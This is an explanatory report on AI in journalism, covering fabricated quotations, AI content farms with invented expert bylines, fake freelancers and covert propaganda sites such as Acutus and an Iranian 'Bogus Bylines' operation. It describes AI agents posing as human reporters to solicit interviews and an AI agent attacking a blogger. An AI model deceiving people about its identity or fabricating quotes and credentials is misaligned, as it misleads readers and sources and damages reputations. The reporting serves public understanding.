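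Fanning sued BNN, Microsoft Corporation and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary. He claims readers took the article to mean he was a criminal who had engaged in sexual acts with minors. The Irish Times' *RTÉ's Dave Fanning initiates defamation case after his photo appeared in article* (2024) describes a hearing on 15 January 2024 at which his barrister called the publication "the new frontier of libel law". Mr Justice Cian Ferriter responded that if faulty AI aggregation was the cause, it was "quite a shocking state of affairs", though he stressed that he was not taking a view. He gave Fanning permission to serve the claim on BNN in Hong Kong, but postponed for a week the question of serving Microsoft Corporation because he had seen no evidence that it had published the article separately. The Irish subsidiary had already set out a defence that it was only an intermediary for other people's content.

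BNN shut down that April, which in practice left Microsoft to answer the claim. The press has not reported a judgment or settlement since. In April 2026 the barrister Michael O'Doherty told a seminar of Dublin solicitors that nobody could yet say with certainty how AI would affect defamation actions in Ireland, because the senior courts had published no decisions on it (Law Society of Ireland, *Law inadequate to AI challenges, DSBA webinar hears*). Fanning's suit had evidently not produced one by then.

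### Errors that need no invention

A language model can make a true account false by attaching it to the wrong person, even when it works only from a newsroom's own reporting. McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee and other American newspapers, has a "Content Scaling Agent" that rewrites its reporters' stories for different audiences. A negotiator for the company assured the Bee's union that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts".

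In April 2026 the Bee used the tool to make a new version of a story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, a congressman who has since resigned. One sentence merged the experiences of different women. The tool could have made this error without inventing anything, because each part of the sentence could have come from the original story. But a report that attributes someone else's account to a woman who alleges assault can badly hurt her, because people may then call her inconsistent.

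McClatchy requires the original reporters to review each new version, but the reporters who reviewed this one missed the mistake. The Bee then deleted the line without a correction, apparently against company policy. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, told CJR that the reporters had confirmed the article was factual. He attributed the change to an editor who thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a certain statement.

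A model can also alter an article after the reporting is finished. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism*, the July version of Press Gazette's list, that the Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT in editing them, against the site's policy. The Sydney Morning Herald took down a piece by an academic who acknowledged that AI had helped her write it. Both cases were breaches of policy, but Tobitt's summary gives no example of a false statement in either. They still created a problem for the editors, because a model asked to tidy a paragraph can change who did what, and an editor who doesn't know which sentences it changed has to check them all.

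### Ordinary negligence, or errors that are harder to notice

These cases can look like simple carelessness. Dupré blames the Ars affair on "something much older than generative AI: human error". Anyone could have searched Shambaugh's blog for the quoted sentences in a few seconds, or asked Poilievre's office for his speech. People also make the same mistakes without AI. Tobitt (2026), in *Dale Vince wins damages on appeal over 'unfair' Daily Mail headline juxtaposition*, reports that the businessman won a three-year fight with the Daily Mail in July 2026, after it misleadingly pictured him next to a headline about a "'sex pest' donor". Nothing in the report suggests that AI was involved, and the mistake is close to the one that hurt Fanning.

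Quotations invented by AI may pose a new difficulty because of how people check articles in practice. An editor with an hour can't trace every sentence to its source, so most will look hardest at whatever seems odd. A language model is built to produce likely words, so a quotation it makes up tends to be roughly what readers expect from that speaker. For example, Conservatives do attack MPs who defect, and Shambaugh was worried about AI agents. A reporter who half-remembers an interview may also feel some doubt or find a gap in the notes, whereas an AI tool supplies a finished sentence already in quotation marks.

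Invented details make false accusations worse because readers tend to take specifics, such as a place or a citation, as signs of research. *Dave Fanning's AI defamation case is at a new frontier of litigation* (Ahern, 2024) describes how ChatGPT accused an American law professor of harassing a student on a class trip to Alaska and cited a newspaper article as its source. Neither the trip nor the article existed.

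The evidence from the newsrooms is mixed on how easily people notice these errors. At the Bee, the people who knew the Swalwell story best read the faulty sentence and let it through, though CJR suggests that the extra work of checking machine-written copy may have been to blame. Shambaugh spotted the invented quotations at once, and Iris needed a day, but both could compare the article with what the speaker had said. The errors seem much easier to notice when the reader has the source open as well as the article.

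By 2026 every journalist had reason to know that language models make up quotations, which made it more careless to publish one unchecked. Careful reading catches many human mistakes but is a poor check on generated ones. Suppose reporters garble four quotations in a thousand and an editor catches three of them because they sound wrong, so one gets into print. If a tool garbles only two in a thousand but both sound right, two get into print. The remedy is to check each quotation against a recording or document, which takes time that the tool was supposed to save.

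Nobody can tell from these cases how often such errors happen, because they are only the ones that somebody caught. Shambaugh could object on a blog that had a large audience that week, Poilievre through his party, and Fanning through a solicitor. A shop owner misquoted in a local paper may never see the article, and her neighbours have little reason to doubt a quotation printed there. A story from a site that few people in Ireland would have known gained credibility in much the same way by appearing on MSN.

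Shambaugh drew a fairly hopeful lesson from the Ars Technica episode, which he saw as "an example of these systems working", meaning trust, reputation and identity. The site had a reputation to protect, its readers knew whom to be angry with, and it admitted the fabrication within days. But he considered the agent that attacked him "untraceable, unaccountable", and its operator came forward only anonymously.

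His point holds for Ars, but the other publishers did less well. The Times took more than two weeks, and the Bee published no correction. Even at Ars, the remedy was incomplete at first. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the full text and give the specific reason for the retraction, because readers told only that the story "did not meet our standards" might think Ars had got the facts of the wider affair wrong. He wrote that some people had already drawn that conclusion. Fanning had a harder time with BNN. His solicitor had to piece together its address from its website and a directory of aid organisations, and neither BNN nor the journalist named on the article answered emails.

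## Invented reporters and news sites run for profit

Many websites that depend on advertising or search traffic publish under the names of reporters who do not exist. Political operations do this too, but often the only aim is money. By contrast, the reporters behind the false quotations at Ars Technica and the New York Times were real people, and both outlets had to answer for their mistakes.

### Why a false byline wrongs readers

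Readers can't check most of what they read, so they go by whether the author was in a position to know. If an accurate article on heart medicine carries the name of a cardiologist who doesn't exist, a patient who follows its advice is lucky, because she would have followed it just as readily if it had been wrong. The publisher also deprived her of a choice, since she might have wanted a second opinion if she had known that no doctor was involved.

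The complaint about invented reporters is weaker when the reporter's expertise hardly matters. A reader who gets the right football score has lost little if the reporter was imaginary. The complaint is strongest for first-person writing, where the author's life is the evidence. For example, a woman's essay about leaving her marriage at fifty is entirely false if she doesn't exist.

### Brown Brothers Media

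In September 2026 the technology news site Futurism exposed Brown Brothers Media, a Singapore company that bought established websites and filled them with AI-generated articles. Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, had founded it in 2020 and ran brands such as Hack Spirit and Ideapod. They worked from Vietnam, where labour was cheap, and at first relied on gig workers in Southeast Asia, according to A.V. Club's *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"*. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) cites former insiders who said that the company fired a large share of its writers in 2024 as it took up generative AI. It bought more sites as it automated further, according to *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

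Brown Brothers Media's purchases included VegOut, a magazine about plant-based food, and Space Daily, which had been running for more than thirty years. In November 2025 it bought Silicon Canals, an 11-year-old Dutch site about technology startups, for a six-figure sum, according to Silicon Canals (2025). The sellers seem not to have known what the company would do with their sites. In the company's announcement, the founder of Silicon Canals praised its "strong commitment to growing independent tech journalism". Maggie Ortlieb, who founded VegOut and ran it for about ten years, later complained that the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website".

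The network published many thousands of generated articles a month, by Futurism's count. It often ran slight variations on one story under very long, emotionally manipulative headlines. These articles regularly filled the top of Google News's "For You" tab and crowded out real reporting, as Harrison Dupré and Christian describe in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026).

Many of the articles carried the names of invented experts. Those on Space Daily included "Dr. Katherine Chen", who supposedly spent fifteen years designing autonomous systems for deep space missions at a NASA laboratory, and "Dr. James Whitfield", supposedly an aerospace medicine researcher at the European Space Agency. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, reports that neither exists. The European Space Agency had no record of Whitfield. NASA declined to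 comment, but its website does not mention a Katherine Chen.

The more than 50 author personas in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's overview belonged to Brown Brothers, a company with far fewer real staff. In *Our Publications*, Brown Brothers Media lists "25+" editors and writers and promises that "named authors with subject-matter expertise" write every article. For 25 people to write 5,000 articles a month, each would have had to finish about ten every working day.

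Brown Brothers Media (2025) claimed more than 50 million page views a month. Outsiders cannot easily verify this, and the company has admitted making up credentials, but the figure is plausible. Futurism estimates ten million a month for Space Daily alone. A.V. Club, summarising the investigation, puts the network ahead of the American public broadcaster NPR and not far behind the Washington Post.

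When Futurism started investigating, the company began deleting large numbers of articles and many author profiles, including Chen's and Whitfield's. It admitted in a statement that before May 2026 its bylines had not identified real people and that "some of those biographies included credentials that were not real". It called this wrong, and said that in May it had stopped using the bylines and begun to remove or correct the older articles. The company said AI assisted its writers, but Futurism concluded that much of the text was entirely generated. The company had also promised "transparent authorship" across its network, around the end of 2025 judging by the order of posts on Brown Brothers Media's *Company News*. Articles were still appearing under the invented experts' names at that time.

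Futurism published its main investigation on 17 September, and by 30 September Brown Brothers had stopped publishing, at least temporarily. Google had offered only a generic comment beforehand. By 5 October the sites had disappeared from Google News, and a search for their exact names found little beyond social media accounts, according to Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026), a Greek news report. Most of the network's readers seem to have come through Google, so losing its place there would have left the company little reason to continue.

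### The South Florida Standard

In May 2026 the news outlet The Florida Trib and the podcast Question Everything found that a local news site called the South Florida Standard had an invented staff. According to Mediaite's *Florida News Site Shuts Down After Getting Busted for Fake AI Reporters*, the editor-in-chief, "Sofia Delgado", was presented as a bilingual mother of two who had grown up in Hialeah, a city near Miami, and "DJ Lattimore" as a sports reporter. Each staff member had a smiling portrait, and some had social media profiles that repeated their biographies and contained no posts.

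The operation used AI to reword articles by real reporters, many of which appear to have come from Florida Politics, a site run by Peter Schorsch. Schorsch said bots copying his site sometimes request so many pages at once that his readers can't open it.

The Trib identified the owner partly through the site's source code, which anyone can view in a browser. With help from Casey Frechette, a journalism professor, its reporters matched the code to two other supposedly local outlets, the Charleston Sentinel in South Carolina and the San Francisco Download. The Tow Center had connected pink slime sites in a similar way. Shared code doesn't prove common ownership, because unrelated sites often use the same software, but further reporting connected all three sites to Drew Chapin, who runs a reputation management firm in Philadelphia. Chapin eventually admitted owning the Standard and said he had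 set up 17 similar sites.

There are two accounts of what the sites were for. An unnamed administrator had told the Trib that the plan was to raise the Standard's search ranking and then sell its web address to an investor. The Trib also noticed that at least nine reporters on the three mastheads had the same names as people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy in recent years. Those people might be glad if a search for their name turned up a business reporter instead. The site said in a statement that AI had generated the names at random and that any resemblance was coincidental. That is possible, since many people share common names, but nine matches is a lot for three small sites whose owner is in the business of burying unwelcome search results.

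If that was the aim, it seems to have failed. Chapin admitted that search engines can distinguish his sites from the New York Times. The 17 sites had more than 3,500 pages and 44,000 visitors, or about 13 visitors a page.

Setting up such a site is very cheap. Chapin showed a reporter how to do it using a $10 web address and a short prompt, from which an AI assistant produced a mission statement, an invented staff with biographies and email addresses, and a set of articles. Mediaite reports that this took 15 minutes, while Harrison Dupré, in *An Entire "Local Newspaper" Just Shut Down*, says it took under 20. Finding readers is much harder, which explains why Brown Brothers paid for old titles that already had an audience and a good reputation with search engines.

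### The AutoBait prompts

Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* describes how DoubleVerify, a cybersecurity firm focused on digital media, discovered more than 200 sites run by a single group, an operation it named AutoBait. The group had accidentally published its prompts by leaving them in the sites' JavaScript, which is code that a website sends to every visitor's browser.

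The prompts were templates for making slideshows. They instructed the model to put the most startling material on the first slides, where it might stop people scrolling past. Headlines had to be completely literal, and each paragraph had to provoke a strong feeling. The model also had to generate pictures that could pass for a stranger's quick phone snapshots.

None of the instructions Axios reports is about accuracy, and the finished articles often made no sense. This did not matter to the operators, who needed visitors to see the advertisements but not to believe the articles or come back. Well-known brands can fund these sites without realising it, because software usually decides where their advertisements appear.

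AutoBait also exploited abandoned web addresses. When an owner stops paying for an address, anyone can register it and inherit any remaining visitors and search ranking. Many of the group's addresses had once hosted legitimate sites, and one was connected to a financial blogger who had died.

DoubleVerify found that each article page cost the group less than $2.25 to generate. Suppose advertisers pay $5 for every thousand page views, a figure chosen only for illustration. A page then covers its cost after

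$2.25 ÷ $5 × 1,000 = 450 views

At the same rate, the 13 visitors to a typical page on Chapin's sites would bring in about six cents if each viewed it once, so advertising was probably not the sites' purpose. Brown Brothers claimed 50 million monthly views, which would bring in $250,000 a month and would help explain a six-figure price for an established site.

### How many AI content farms there are

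AI content farms are websites that publish large amounts of generated text while looking like human-run outlets. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, had identified 3,006 of them by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. It counts a site only if its generated news content is largely undisclosed and made to look human-written, according to Winsome Marketing's *There Are 3,000 Fake News Sites Running on AI*. Some of these sites exist for advertising revenue and others for targeted disinformation. NewsGuard finds them with Pangram Labs, whose detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text, so the count depends partly on the detector's accuracy.

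The true number is probably higher. Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck* summarises Knibbs's reporting for Wired on an entrepreneur in Serbia who ran over 2,000 sites by himself. He had taken over the web addresses of abandoned titles, including the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily. Some of his sites may have closed since, and some may not have posed as news. Even so, it is unlikely that one man ran close to two-thirds of the world's total.

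The count is also a poor measure of how many people read these sites, because Space Daily, with perhaps ten million page views a month, would add only one to it, while Chapin's sites would add 17.

### Freelancers who do not exist

Reputable publications can also run articles by an invented reporter when the work is submitted as freelance. Margaux Blanchard, a supposed freelancer published in Wired and Business Insider, was exposed in 2025 by two quite different mistakes.

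Blanchard offered Jacob Furedi, the editor of a newsletter called Dispatch, a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that had become a secretive training ground for death investigators. Furedi was keen on the idea until he could find no trace of the town. He contacted Press Gazette, which found similar problems in Blanchard's published work, as Joshi recounts in *The fake journalist and AI writing our news*. For example, a Wired feature about couples who married in online spaces quoted people with no online presence. Press Gazette concluded that the articles were probably AI-generated fiction. Wired, Business Insider and the San Francisco site SFGate removed them.

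Wired had become suspicious because an invoice did not match Blanchard's name. The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, later caught the fake author of an opinion column in the same way, according to Press Gazette. Editors and freelancers often communicate only by email, and a language model can write the pitch, the article and the replies to an editor's questions. But somebody has to receive the fee, and the accounts department can compare the name on the payment account with the byline.

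Business Insider later deleted at least 34 more personal essays under 13 other bylines, according to The Daily Beast's *Business Insider Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*. The essays contained contradictions that an editor reading them one at a time would have missed. "Tim Stevensen" had two daughters and a son in one essay and "sons" in another four months later, according to *The fake writers behind those pulled Business Insider essays* (Roush, 2025). Other authors had supplied photographs, supposedly of themselves, that came from elsewhere on the internet.

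At least one of the 13 names belongs to a real writer. He denied writing for any outlet and said that someone had recently compromised his email account. But Talking Biz News quotes a newspaper's finding that he had posted the essay on his X account in August, and that the post disappeared after the paper contacted him. A suspicious byline may therefore be an invented name, a stolen one, or that of a real person who doesn't want to admit to writing the article.

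The invoice check works only on writers who want the publication to pay them. In 2026 Press Gazette questioned whether four prolific finance writers existed. Their articles had promoted particular cryptocurrencies in outlets including Forbes and HuffPost, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (2026). In September Waugh raised the same question about four more writers in *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (2026). Hacker Noon and Information Age took articles down, according to PPC Land's *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist*. Failing to find the writers doesn't prove that they are invented. If they are, whoever gains from the promotion could pay for the articles, and the editor might never see an invoice.

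Calling an organisation named in an article can also expose a fake. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five invented EFF experts within two months. EFF could check the names against its own staff list, but no such list exists for private individuals such as couples who marry online.

### Pen names, ghostwriters and drafts

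A fake byline can deceive readers whether or not a language model wrote the article. In 2023 Futurism found that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews by "Drew Ortiz", "Sora Tanaka" and other invented writers with synthetic portraits, according to Vincent's *Authenticity In The AI Content Era Will Not Come Cheap*. The magazine's publisher removed the reviews after Futurism asked about them, according to Gizmodo. AdVon, the contractor behind the reviews, said that humans had written them, but Futurism doubted this. In an investigation excerpted on downes.ca, Futurism describes an AdVon training video in which a manager opens a list of the best yoga mats credited to an invented reviewer. The article's source field contains "AI".

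Even if AdVon was right, readers were misled, because they thought a particular reviewer with relevant experience was advising them. In an older case, a team of men made up a woman called Rachel Brewson, whose account of a break-up over Donald Trump went viral. Jezebel's *The Team of Men Behind Rachel Brewson* quotes one of them saying "we do this all the time".

A pen name can be innocent, but it becomes deceptive when it adds qualifications or experiences that the writer lacks. A nurse might write about conditions on her ward under another name to protect her job, with an editor who knows who she is. Readers have the wrong name but are right about everything that gives them a reason to trust her, and the editor can pass on a complaint. A copywriter who signs an article "Dr. Katherine Chen, former NASA engineer" is also inventing a career, which gives readers a false reason to trust the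 article.

A ghostwritten article carries the name of a real person who did not write it. Few readers imagine that a government minister writes every newspaper column personally, and the minister approves the text and takes the blame for it. Without that approval, a real name can mislead as badly as an invented one. In 2012 a former copy editor at Journatic complained that her byline was on Houston Chronicle stories she had not reported or written, and Poynter (2012) identified 11 of them. CJR's *When the Pink Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* describes the site Sriwijaya News, which credits the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour with dozens of articles a day, on subjects from football to the price of Bitcoin. This wrongs Amanpour as well as the readers, since strangers may blame her for what the site publishes.

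A real reporter who lets a model write the first draft is the hardest case. If she did the interviews, gave the model her notes and checked every sentence before signing, she is in much the same position as the minister. Readers may wrongly assume that she chose each word, but they are right that she knows the story and will answer for it. She still deceives them if her publication has promised that its journalists write without AI. If she had the model turn a press release into an article and called nobody, the byline suggests reporting she never did, whatever the publication's policy.

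Some publishers avoid the problem by not naming a person. Quartz credited its generated articles to the "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom", and the car site Jalopnik used "Jalopnik Bot". Jalopnik's byline is clearer, because a hurried reader could take Quartz's for a team of journalists. An honest byline doesn't make an article accurate, though. Futurism found that the Quartz articles had cited other sites' AI-generated articles as sources.

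## Attack articles and propaganda ordered by people

Someone who orders an article to damage an opponent or help a client may need only a few dozen of the right readers, whereas Brown Brothers Media needed millions of page views to make money. The person ordering the article usually doesn't want readers to know who paid for it. Language models now do much of the writing for such people, though how much work humans still do varies widely.

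### How The Wire by Acutus produced its articles

The Wire by Acutus was a news site that opened on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in under four months, on subjects such as AI policy, Senate races and drug prices. It advertised "expert-sourced journalism" but had no bylines or named editors. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, exposed the site on 24 April 2026 in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published in the group's Model Republic. He reported that when he ran every article through Pangram's AI detector, it classed 69% as fully generated, another 28% as partly generated, and the remaining three articles as human-written.

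Johnston had evidence besides the detector's result because the operators, like the AutoBait group, had left parts of their system in the site's JavaScript. These parts included a form for entering a topic, background information for the AI, and suggested questions for an "AI interviewer". One button generated a draft and another generated a replacement. Other tools extracted quotations from research notes and checked the grammar.

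A model then reviewed the draft in several passes. It scored quote accuracy and source verification, among other things, out of 100 and assigned a separate fact-checking status. It also listed problems and proposed corrections, which a user apparently accepted or rejected. Some entries kept the earlier wording in a field called "aiOriginalText", which strongly suggests that a model had written the draft.

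The site also made its story database public, including the timestamps of these reviews. A median of 44 seconds passed between the first resolved problem in an article and the last, and someone typically pressed publish about 10 seconds later. At that pace, reviewing all 94 articles would have taken about 85 minutes. Acutus published 42 of them even though the reviewing model's overall verdict was "needs_revision".

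Someone probably just clicked through a list of suggestions, since checking even one quotation against its source can easily take 44 seconds. But these figures don't prove that nobody read the articles. An editor could have spent an hour on a draft before resolving the first problem, and some of the "needs_revision" labels may date from before the corrections.

The operators seem to have wanted AI systems to use the site too. They let any publisher reprint the articles for free, gave AI companies' web crawlers permission to copy them, and added a file for language models in which they promised a "strict zero-hallucination editorial standard". A chatbot that used an Acutus article as a source could have repeated the article's argument to people who had never heard of Acutus.

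### The reporter called Michael Chen

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from "Michael Chen" asking him to comment for an Acutus story about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email already gave the article's full title, framed the subject in loaded terms and offered only a written interview. Johnston found no reporter of that name connected with Acutus, and Pangram classified the email as fully AI-generated. Chen had also written to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* dates that email to February and describes its subject as "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

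Johnston concluded that Chen was probably an AI agent. The site's code refers to a "reporter agent" and to interviews "submitted by the agent", which would explain why Calvin could not have a phone call. The code does not prove that the agent contacted Calvin, since a person could have pasted generated text into an email.

At least one expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, did talk to Acutus. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with what he called a production of independent journalists. The article that quoted him, about hiring people for their skills, appeared eight days before a bill on the subject reached the floor of the House of Representatives. The quotes are presumably accurate, but if Johnston is right about the agent, Fuller gave his views to software posing as a reporter and might have refused if he had known.

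Other quotations in Acutus articles appear to come from pages already on the web. Several came from unnamed Republican staffers or strategists, some "close to Senate leadership". Johnston suspects that the operators fed these lines to the model.

### The article about John Sherman

John Sherman, a former broadcast journalist who campaigns on the dangers of AI, suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks. Acutus published an article criticising him for the remark. The subject was fair, since an advocate who talks about arson can expect a reporter to ask what he meant.

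The article went beyond the remark to Sherman's video production and consulting firm, which has nothing to do with the podcast. Acutus named every client on the firm's list and reported that it had asked each one whether it knew about his statements and intended to keep working with him. None agreed to comment, but Acutus reported that one had "privately indicated" it no longer worked with Sherman. Acutus also named a former lieutenant governor who advises his non-profit, and wrote that she had not replied and "did not denounce the calls for violence".

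This is a hit piece because it pressures the people around Sherman to condemn him. The client list doesn't explain what he said about data centres and only shows readers which businesses to complain to. The line about the adviser also treats her silence as evidence against her, although she may never have seen the messages or may have taken them for spam.

In Johnston's account, Sherman predicted what other people would do, but the phrase "calls for violence" suggests that he urged them to do it. Whether that difference is enough for a defamation claim would depend on his exact words and on how an ordinary reader would understand the article. A model or a hostile editor can make this kind of change while keeping the original quotation intact.

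An article like this can hurt its target before anyone reads it. Acutus, which looked like a news organisation preparing a story, sent each client a question implying that Sherman had become a liability. A cautious company might drop him at that point. Acutus had hardly any readers, but it contacted people whose opinion of Sherman affected his income. It isn't known whether software or a person wrote to them.

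### Who was behind Acutus

The code is good evidence of how Acutus made its articles, but Johnston did not find an owner's name in it. He inferred one from other clues, in several steps.

The first clue was Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs. Johnston found only four posts on X linking to Acutus, and Hynes had written one and shared another. Acutus also quoted Hynes, speaking for Novus, praising the New Hampshire governor's housing policy, which matched the aims of a home builders' association on Novus's client list. Several other Acutus articles favoured Novus's clients. A connection between Novus and the site is therefore plausible, but sharing helpful articles and giving quotes to an obscure site is also normal work for a publicist. Johnston prints no reply from Hynes or Novus, and neither does Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are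 Pretending to Be Human Journalists*.

Novus's client list also includes Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive at the time, Zac Moffatt, co-led Leading the Future. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, and it supports candidates who oppose strict AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given it $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Acutus's articles about AI, roughly 15% of its output, made many of the same arguments as the super PAC.

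These connections don't prove that anyone passed along money or instructions. Targeted Victory has many clients, and Novus could have worked for it on something else. Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and "not a smoking gun". Johnston was also fairly careful, writing that the super PAC "may be" using Acutus, although his headline was bolder. He also had a personal stake, since he believes the same political operation used an anonymous account to attack him.

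Leading the Future then supplied better evidence than Johnston had. Obsolete, a publication critical of the AI industry, quotes the super PAC's full reply, which began "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article". The super PAC said that a third-party vendor appeared to have used Acutus without its knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. It did not name the vendor or say what the vendor had ordered, and its statement leaves open whether anyone at the super PAC wanted articles about critics.

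Obsolete makes a stronger claim, writing that Build American AI, a non-profit linked to the super PAC, had paid a contractor that used AI journalists to smear critics. PauseAI wrote that the ownership trail appeared to lead back to OpenAI. Neither the code nor the super PAC's statement establishes either claim.

OpenAI denies any part in the super PAC's work. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), it said it had not donated to super PACs and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also rejected astroturfing, disguising a sponsored campaign as the spontaneous views of ordinary people.

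Accounts of the funding conflict. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told a reporter by text message in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published the message along with denials from OpenAI and the super PAC. Leamer may have been treating Brockman's donation as the company's, but he was in a good position to know who paid for his work. Transformer also reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, gave advice when the super PAC was starting up. The company says he has no current involvement. None of this concerns Acutus directly, and no public evidence so far shows that OpenAI ordered or knew about Acutus's articles.

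Days after OpenAI's statement, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors had been running several anonymous accounts on X. Contractors appear repeatedly in this story because they are useful to a client who wants an attack without the blame. The client can set a general aim, let someone else choose the targets, and later truthfully say that it never saw the article.

Acutus was still online in August but had published nothing since it was exposed, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), which called the site a "dismal failure" with almost no traffic.

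### Why a hidden sponsor matters

On 24 January 2026 Acutus published an attack on pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers. Ten days later President Trump signed a law reforming them. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group, had spent a record $38.19 million on lobbying in 2025 while pressing for that reform. PhRMA is a client of Novus. The internal source log for the Acutus article lists "PhRMA statements", though the published text quotes nobody from the group.

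Everything in the article could have been true, and pharmacy benefit managers have plenty of critics who have never worked for a drug company. But a reader who knew that the drug industry had supplied material would wonder what the article had left out, such as the manufacturers' part in high prices. A reader who thinks the reporter is disinterested has no reason to look for the omission. Hiding the sponsor therefore misleads people about how much weight to give the facts, and a fact-checker won't catch this by checking each line.

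Political groups had found ways to get this advantage without language models. In the 90 days before October 2026, the main super PAC supporting Senate Republicans and an affiliated group that keeps its donors secret spent more than $1.3 million on Facebook advertisements attacking Democrats through pages that pose as news outlets. Tharp (2026), in *To persuade voters, campaigns and PACs make their own news brands*, adds that both parties use the method. Columbia Journalism Review describes a more open version, Restoration News, which discloses its political donors but reaches readers through Metric Media's network of supposedly local sites. Readers there may not know about the donors.

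Generated text makes the disguise easier to maintain, because Acutus could surround its attacks with articles on nuclear energy and franchising with very little extra work.

### Invented columnists from Iran

In September 2026 the Port St. Joe Star, a tiny weekly in Florida, ran a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", which warned that Americans would go on paying for the war in Iran after the fighting ended. On 8 October OpenAI announced that Hoskins did not exist and that people in Iran had used ChatGPT to produce his work. The company's report, *Disrupting AI-enabled false-front operations*, named the operation "Bogus Bylines".

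Hoskins was one of seven invented bylines. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), a German news report, lists "Sophia Gonzalez" and "Michael Harrison" among the others. Most had biographies placing them in the United States, and the operators gave them accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X. OpenAI's public checking tool confirmed that the photograph beside Hoskins's column came from the company's image tools.

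The operators wrote their prompts in Persian and disguised their location. They had ChatGPT check and revise articles, which suggests that people wrote at least some of the first drafts, although other coverage describes the articles simply as AI-generated. ChatGPT also wrote the covering letters to editors when the operators offered the articles to small and medium-sized online outlets around the world. According to the Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*, OpenAI thought AI had added fluent language and editorial skill, among other things. A persuasive column in natural American English would once have needed a writer who knew the United States well.

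The campaign placed around 100 articles in at least 20 outlets, according to the Ukrainian news report *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026). *گزارش اوپن‌ای‌آی از شبکه‌ای با منشأ ایران*, from Radio Farda, the Persian service of a US-funded broadcaster, gives a similar number of articles but only 12 outlets. Two of the larger outlets, Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor, together have more than three million Facebook followers, which is an upper limit on how many people read Hoskins there.

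Many of the articles described what the war was costing Americans. Plenty of real Americans opposed the war for that reason, and an editor could reasonably have published the same argument from one of them. The articles were deceptive because they misrepresented who was making the argument. A Florida reader would probably react differently to a complaint about the cost of the war if they knew it came from an anonymous writer working in Iran and not from a fellow American. Stauffer (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Iranian Operation Using AI to Impersonate Journalists, Spread Disinformation*, a post on a conservative blog, quotes a description of the personas as a way "to launder geopolitical, conflict-related messaging into their target audiences". The network's social media comments were cruder. They portrayed the United States as aggressive and Iran as a victim, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based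 network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026).

OpenAI thinks a commercial firm probably ran the campaign for a client. If so, someone who traced Hoskins to the firm would still have to find out who hired it. The Iranian government is an obvious suspect, but evidence that the operators were in Iran doesn't show who paid them.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because only OpenAI can see what its users typed, and the company has an interest in appearing vigilant. But the articles are public, and OpenAI's account has some independent support. "Michael Harrison" had already attracted attention in March, when Meta acted against an Iranian campaign on its own platforms. OpenAI could also read the prompts, whereas Johnston, in the Acutus case, had to infer what had happened from a website.

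### A false accusation against Kamala Harris

In September 2024, while Kamala Harris was running for president, a website calling itself KBSF-TV falsely reported that she had hit a 13-year-old girl with her car in San Francisco in 2011 and driven away, leaving the girl paralysed. The city had no such television station. The site's address was about two weeks old, the police had no record of the crash, and the picture of a damaged car came from an accident in Guam.

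The article included a video of a woman who said she was the victim, "Alicia Brown". Microsoft's threat analysts concluded later that month that she was an actor and that the video came from a Russian group they call Storm-1516.

The fake station gave the video a believable origin. People who see an anonymous clip may ask who filmed it and why nobody reported the crash at the time. A link to what looks like a local broadcaster seems to answer both questions. Social media accounts then spread the story to people who would never visit the site, many of whom saw only the video or a one-line summary. Microsoft put the number of views in the millions.

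The security company Recorded Future calls the network of websites behind such stories CopyCop and now treats it as the same operation as Storm-1516. In 2024 the company reported that the network was using a language model to take articles from real news outlets and rewrite them with a political slant. Some published articles still contained traces of the network's instructions to the model. The rewritten articles served as cover, as the petrol prices did on Metric Media's sites. A person may well have written the accusation against Harris, and people had to find an actor and film her.

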